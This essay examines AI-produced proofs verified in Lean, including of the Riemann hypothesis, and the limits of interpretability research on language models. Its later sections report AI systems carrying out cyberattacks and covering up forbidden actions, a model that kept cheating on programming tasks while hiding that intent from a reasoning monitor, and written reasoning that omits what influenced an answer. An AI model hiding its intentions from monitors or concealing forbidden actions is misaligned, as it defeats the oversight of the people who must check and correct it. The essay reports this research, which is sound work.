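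Such a check can still mislead people. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London advises readers of AI-written code to ask whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, whether the code compiles, whether it really proves that statement, and whether it exploits an error in the kernel. Computers can answer most of these questions, but only someone who understands the mathematics can answer the first.

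In October OpenAI released more than 700 papers, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), counts about 38 cases in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its code proves only a lesser, intermediate result. OpenAI had published the code alongside the papers without claiming that it proved their main theorems.

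In late October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Physicists use this theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that it was mathematically well defined. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians examined the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced. The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed by OpenAI's model was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

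Within a month, experts knew exactly what the AI had proved and had corrected OpenAI's account of it. They also recognised in the proof the earlier work on which the construction rests, and found that OpenAI had not properly credited it. The rest of the proof is less well understood. Douglas and colleagues plan meetings to help people understand the result, first for their own extended group and eventually for other physicists.

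A statement can be much easier to understand than its proof. On 23 November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the table has a and b in its first row and c and d in its second, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, both are sums of more than two billion billion products. A shortcut gives the determinant with only a few thousand multiplications. According to the new theorem, the permanent has no comparable shortcut that uses only additions and multiplications. A first-year student can understand this statement, however difficult the proof turns out to be. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow called the theorem the year's most important result in his field, at least for now.

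### Proofs that experts soon followed

One of the results OpenAI released in October concerns prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard formula for estimating this count gives 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error for primes below x never grows much faster than the square root of x. The "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" sets a looser limit on the error, but most known consequences of the full hypothesis also follow from it.

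OpenAI announced its proof of the weaker statement on 6 October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), published thirteen days later, describes how human experts had worked through the proof. Two of them, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had developed some of the techniques used in it. Mathematicians had long expected that any such proof would need new concepts, but this one needed none. Dunn described it as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

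Some results found with AI could be explained briefly. In early September, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, showed with substantial help from AI that solutions to certain fluid equations can "blow up", or become infinite after a finite time. Buckmaster explained the key ideas by phone to Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, and Tao (2026) summarised the strategy in a few sentences. It starts with a slow flow and adds small, rapid ripples in one place. The flow amplifies these ripples until they dominate, just as the next set is added. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments, and had to publish before they had finished doing so.

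The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was harder to read. The hypothesis concerns puzzles like the one with 300 switches, which computer scientists call 3-SAT. With n switches, trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. There are faster methods, but the hypothesis said that for some fixed c greater than 0, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. OpenAI's model found a method that needs about 2 to the following power:

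n × log(log n) / √(log n)

If we leave out constants and take logarithms to base 2, the power for a puzzle with 2¹⁶ switches is n × 4/4, which is no better than trying everything. With 2²⁵⁶ switches, it is n × 8/16, or half of n. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c.

Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the Exponential Time Hypothesis, found the first version of the disproof unreadable. Two days after the announcement, though, Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recommended a more accessible proof. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted one that aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest possible method. Another researcher had already drawn a new consequence from the disproof. By late November, blogs were discussing the result. Siggy (2026), whose doctorate is in physics, outlined the argument in *The disproof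 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, and Cook (2026) reported a still simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider also calculates from the details of OpenAI's paper that the method simply tries every setting for any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every puzzle that could fit in a computer's memory. OpenAI's paper does not mention this, and nobody could learn it from Lean's acceptance of the proof, so Szeider had to follow how the method works.

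These examples count against the idea that experts cannot understand what they cannot discover unaided, but they leave gaps. An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude discovered the company's own refutation, and the web page for Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) rates human understanding of that paper as "some parts".

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, and of a more general version, that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and no written explanation. A person reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about sixteen years to finish it.

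It took one day to establish that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each of Buzzard's questions. Number theorists had already vetted the formal statement, which was in Lean's standard library before Alpöge began. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved that statement. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including one written by Joachim Breitner. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls that AI models had become very good at finding errors in Lean's kernel. His checker comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false proof.

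After the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was announced, nobody could yet explain the result. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same complaint more angrily, and adds that nobody could reasonably claim to be responsible for such a document. It also says that no mathematician could be fully certain of the proof. Checks completed the next day largely answered that objection, but they didn't explain why the theorem is true.

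The proof's length makes its ideas seem harder than they are. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000. He also guessed that most of it would prove unnecessary. Formal proofs are long in any case. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a step so obvious that he left it out when he explained the proof to readers in 2025. The step is only that a computer can quickly carry out some very simple operations one after another, yet it is very complicated to express in Lean.

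Mathematicians have begun to work out what the proof contains. Tao's first impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was that it uses the full power of the Langlands program, a network of results and conjectures that connects number theory with the study of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought it drew on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The neuroscientist Tony Zador made an automatic map of the fields the proof uses. He reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics, though he warns that he is not a mathematician himself. He compares the proof to Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by searching further than a person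 could.

If that is right, the proof is hard to understand mainly because it combines more existing mathematics than any one person knows. Specialists could then divide it among themselves, as they did with the classification of finite simple groups. But the Lean and Mathlib communities expect it to also contain new ideas, and nobody has yet said what they are.

Tao ranked three AI-assisted results that appeared on the same day by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last. The first was a readable proof that a simple model of fluid flow can blow up without any outside force. The second was a similar proof for the Navier–Stokes equations. Its strategy was clear, but nobody had yet written it up properly. Tao expected the Riemann proof to take some time to digest, but pointed out that mathematicians could at least ask its human author, Alpöge, for help. Alpöge had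 guided Claude for months, though by his own account it had far outpaced him near the end.

### Human proofs are hard too

Two weeks is a short time to spend on a proof of this size. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, posted in 2002 and 2003, was less than a hundred pages long, and experts needed about three years to write out a full account.

In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls how, as a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad until he was satisfied with every step. When he began to present it, his supervisor stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He had checked that each step was valid, which is roughly what Lean's kernel does. He felt that he really understood the theorem only years later, after he and a colleague found a different way to prove it. He gave up on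 fully understanding several other famous proofs, all by people.

A mathematician's failure to follow an AI's proof is poor evidence that the proof is beyond human minds. Fortnow points out that readers can now ask an AI to help them past a difficult step, which he could not do. He found that Claude wrote clearer versions of some of OpenAI's papers than the ones OpenAI published.

AI models can also help people find problems in proofs. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page attempted proof of the same theorem that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Torres notes, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

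### The precedent of the four-colour theorem

More time and better explanations may not always be enough for people to understand a machine's result. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. They imagined the smallest map that needed five. They listed nearly two thousand arrangements of countries and proved that any such map must contain at least one. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to show that if a map with one of these arrangements needed five colours, some smaller map would too. This contradicts the assumption that the first map was the smallest, so no such map exists.

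Many mathematicians disliked the proof of the four colour theorem because nobody could check the computer's part by hand and the proof did not seem to explain why four colours are enough. In the 1990s another team cut the number of arrangements to check to 633 but still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of the proof, which removed any reasonable doubt that the theorem was true but did not make it clearer why.

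Appel and Haken understood their proof in a way that nobody yet understands Alpöge's, because they had devised the strategy and knew what each calculation was for. A patient person could work through any single case, but people could not take in all of them. If the Riemann proof turns out to be like this, mathematicians may come to know its strategy well and still have to trust a computer for much of the detail. That would be a limit on human memory and time, and would not show that the proof contained a concept people could not form.

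### Why this evidence goes only so far

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such results should not count as proofs, because a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since the Riemann hypothesis is true whatever anyone calls Alpöge's code. But they are right that mathematicians want understanding and insight. Sanderson (2026) writes in *If math is more than proof* that proofs used to serve as a stand-in for understanding, but no longer can if a machine can produce them without understanding. He proposes that universities reward people for explaining why an argument takes the form it does.

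Machines may produce more results than people have time to understand. Before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao warned that an AI solution could keep the problem from leading to further advances. The answer would make little difference to weather forecasting, for example, so much of the problem's value lay in the ideas people would develop while trying to solve it. Specialists took almost two weeks to unpack one proof from OpenAI's October release, which they had strong reasons to study first. They may never study most of the others. A society could therefore fall further and further behind its machines even if people could understand any single result they chose to work on.

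The mathematical results are also weaker evidence about cognitive closure than they might seem. The models behind them learned from human mathematics, so it is not surprising that their proofs combine ideas people already had. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned from no human games, but chess is a narrow domain with fixed rules. None of these programs is a superintelligence, and a superintelligence might not be limited to the concepts in its training data.

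People had also asked all these questions themselves. Mathematicians can apply Buzzard's first test, whether a formal statement means what it should, to the Riemann hypothesis only because they already know what the hypothesis says. The Yang–Mills committee could see that a theorem was too weak because its members had spent their careers working with the theory the theorem was supposed to describe. A superintelligence might prove theorems about objects it had defined for its own purposes, and people would then have to learn what those theorems were about before they could try to understand the proofs.

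## How far people can analyse the inner workings of AI models

People can follow a machine's proof without knowing anything about the computation that found it. Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI model's behaviour by studying the computation inside it. Unlike neuroscientists, they can read every number in the system they study, stop it at any step, change one value and run it again. But nobody can yet fully explain how a leading language model produces a single sentence.

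### Why having every number is not enough

A neural network consists largely of simple units called neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a fixed weight, adds up the results and another fixed number, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Researchers call this output the neuron's activation and say the neuron "fires" when its activation is high.

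Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, which can each be 0 or 1, and two neurons. The first neuron computes a + b and the second computes a + b − 1. The network's output is the first activation minus twice the second.

| a | b | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Eight numbers define this network: 1, 1 and 0 for the first neuron, 1, 1 and −1 for the second, and 1 and −2 for the output. Someone could know all eight without noticing that the network detects whether exactly one input is on. The first neuron counts the inputs that are on, and the second fires only if both are. The output subtracts twice the second neuron's value from the first's, which leaves 0 when both inputs are on. A circuit is a group of connected components that does a job like this.

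Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 32 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Reading them at one per second would take about a thousand years. Nobody chose their values; a training program adjusted them little by little until the model's predictions improved. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly but do not know why it results in the behaviour they see.

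Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron, the obvious place to start analysing a model, was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. In the best-known example, a neuron in an image-labelling program responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Many researchers blamed "superposition", in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own pair of activations, with the pairs pointing 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). To test for a concept, the network multiplies the current activations by that concept's pair and adds the two results. It gets 1 if the concept is present alone and −½ if one of the others is, and it can treat −½ as zero. This works well as long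 as two concepts rarely occur together. But the first neuron is then active for all three concepts, so researchers could not match it to a single one.

Researchers therefore trained additional networks to translate the neurons' activity into a much longer list of "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and each ideally corresponds to one concept, such as Texas or rhyming words.

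### Tracing a model's steps

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, produces its answers. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features stood in for the neurons. For a given piece of text, they graphed the features that affected the answer and how those features influenced one another. They then removed the unimportant features and manually grouped those with related meanings.

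In one case, researchers gave the model the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised this answer from a similar sentence, and the graph did show a shortcut of this kind. But it also showed two real steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

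The graph described the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, it answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas, there would be no reason to expect this.

The team also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total at about 92, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The method it actually used is easy to understand, but nobody could have learned it from the model's description.

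Lindsey and colleagues chose which successes to present. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model did not reproduce the original exactly, and the team could not interpret the difference. They also took the model's attention patterns (the weights it gives to earlier words) as given, without explaining what produced them.

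### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups went back to studying individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a circuit of about a hundred neurons was enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. They also found the steps from city to state to capital again, without using a replacement model.

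In October, Nick Cammarata made a much bolder claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped discover the puzzling neurons in image models. He now believes that researchers, himself included, misread them. In his view, the neuron that fired for cats and cars, for example, was responding to a V shape that both have.

Neurons in many recent language models can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs, while 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He thinks most apparent mixtures of jobs arise as a neuron's job expands during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do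 it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even by its most generous measure. That figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent come from different models and standards, so comparing them does not show how much understanding has grown. Cammarata also warns that the 90 per cent depends on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak activations the researcher considers. For example, one neuron fires strongly for the *Titanic* and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, which might be one job or several.

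His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of these neurons' activations to zero at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single job or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some really did have several.

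In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. They describe a neuron that fires for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel and about a program for cracking passwords. The subjects are unrelated, but the program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

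### Doubts about complete understanding

Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that other specialists were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University regarded it as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the general picture much.

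Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because understanding individual neurons is different from understanding what they do together. Knowing that one neuron makes "John" more likely does not explain how a model writes a program or why it refuses a request, since thousands of neurons contribute to each word. Qwen3-32B also has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so an unexplained 2 to 4 per cent would be 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

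Nanda's team had given up on complete understanding a year earlier. In December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular problems and measuring whether its methods helped. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

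Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's activations. They might record the activations for a thousand harmful and a thousand harmless requests, then find the weighted sum that best separates the two groups. They can then use the probe to detect new harmful requests without learning how the model recognises them. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to research on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, in which pushing the activations in one direction had worked better than more complex methods.

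Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by taking them apart, but it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about eighteen months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). One reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why while the answer is still useful.

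Both teams have concluded that complete understanding is too far away to wait for and that partial understanding is already useful, but neither has shown that complete understanding is impossible. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the second part of the Anthropic neuron study, gives some support to the claim that partial understanding is useful. It found that neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model, although the neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

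### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text explains the answer only if the model depends on what it writes, so researchers still have reason to study the neurons. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the 2025 research, describes a mathematical example in which Claude started from the number the calculation was supposed to reach and then found steps leading to it.

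In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often AI models' written reasoning mentions something that influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A, and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Training a model further by rewarding correct answers made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

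Training can also make a model's written reasoning less revealing or harder to understand. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks whenever a second model found an intention to cheat in the first model's reasoning. After enough of this training, the first model still cheated but no longer wrote about it. In the same year, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found that the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 used ordinary words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" in ways that were hard to interpret.

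The models in those studies are now old. Lindsey reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These comparisons don't separate the effect of more training from that of other changes, but they suggest that people can no longer rely on written reasoning to show how a model reached its answer.

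Researchers can look for the unwritten steps inside the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "J-lens", a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In their tests, it revealed intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than earlier versions did. In the Dallas example, such a step would be Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

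### Whether larger models are harder to explain

Cammarata's experiments with image models suggest that models do not become harder to explain as they grow. He trained versions of one improved design, the largest 300 times the size of the smallest, and found them broadly legible at every size. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This matters because if models did become harder to explain with size, a superintelligence might be beyond analysis even if present models are not.

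inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured something different in 23 open language models. For each token, which is a word or piece of a word, the study kept only a model's most active neurons and found how many it needed for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent, the figure from Goodfire's experiment. The smallest Gemma 3 model, from Google, needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons and the largest only 21.5 per cent. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was much higher. The same happened in the other three families of this type:

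| Family | Size in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Suppose every neuron had an accurate description that took five seconds to read. Reading the descriptions of the neurons that mattered for a single token would take about 19 hours for the smallest Gemma model and almost 400 hours for the largest. Larger models therefore seem to have parts that are at least about as easy to understand as those of smaller models, but far too many for anyone to consider together. The largest model in the study had 35 billion parameters, and leading models are much bigger and have secret designs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters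 (2026) regrets that nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether Goodfire's methods work on leading models, though at least some of the work will probably carry over.

### Not yet analysed, or not analysable

When researchers cannot explain part of a model, they may lack the right tools, or the part may have no explanation that a person could hold in mind. The neuron for cats and cars is a reason not to conclude too quickly that no such explanation exists. Many specialists considered it an arbitrary mixture for years before one of them found a simple explanation.

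Researchers could test whether the unexplained parts of a model are just unanalysed or beyond human analysis. They would replace parts of the model with what they believe those parts do, and measure how much worse the model becomes. Tigges and colleagues did this for single neurons. They switched a neuron off, then substituted the activations that another AI predicted from a written description of it. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. If the remaining damage keeps shrinking as descriptions improve, the rest of the model is probably just unanalysed. If it stops shrinking whatever method people try, and the only accurate descriptions are nearly as long as the model itself, that would be evidence of a limit to human analysis.

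Chaitin, whose work on the length of programs Scheffel relied on, showed that any given set of axioms has a fixed level of complexity beyond which it cannot prove that a string has no shorter description. Researchers can show that a model is analysable by analysing it, but for a large enough model they could never prove by this route that no shorter complete account exists.

The clearest sign of a limit on the concepts people can form, rather than a limit on length, would be a feature that one AI could teach another to recognise, but that no person could learn from any number of examples. The second AI would show it had learned the feature by predicting when it was active. The poles that Cammarata has not explained would be a natural place to look for such a feature, though some of them may be noise or another V shape.

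Researchers also disagree about what they are looking for. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that the field lacks a clear account of what computation in a network consists of, including how to tell where a circuit begins and ends. An analysis can fail because it divides the model in the wrong places, just as a biologist would fail to understand an animal by cutting it into equal cubes.

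### Explanations written and tested by AI

Nobody could examine millions of neurons by hand, so researchers increasingly give the work to AI. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it. A separate model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text, an easier test than telling apart two passages on similar subjects. An AI could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

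People can still understand the resulting descriptions, such as that a neuron fires for references to Colorado, and the judge only tests whether they are true. A person can also check the AI's work by sampling it. If she checks 300 of a million descriptions at random and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are wrong, because with a higher error rate she would very probably have found one. Sampling helps less if the few wrong descriptions concern the neurons behind some rare and dangerous behaviour, or if the AI can tell which ones she will check.

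If people cannot follow an explanation of an AI model and only another AI can check it, they learn only that the explanation exists and has passed a test, much as they can learn from the proof checker Lean that a theorem is true. This may be a good reason to trust the model if the AI checker is reliable, but people still don't understand how the model works.

Some scientists hope that AI could also make such explanations easier to follow. Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, probably soon, and calls this the "dystopia of future science". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks tools that may themselves use AI could break the solutions into manageable pieces. Such tools could do the same for the workings of a model. As with a very long proof, some people would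 also have to understand how the pieces fit together. If only an AI could do that, people would have to rely on its account of how the whole model behaves.
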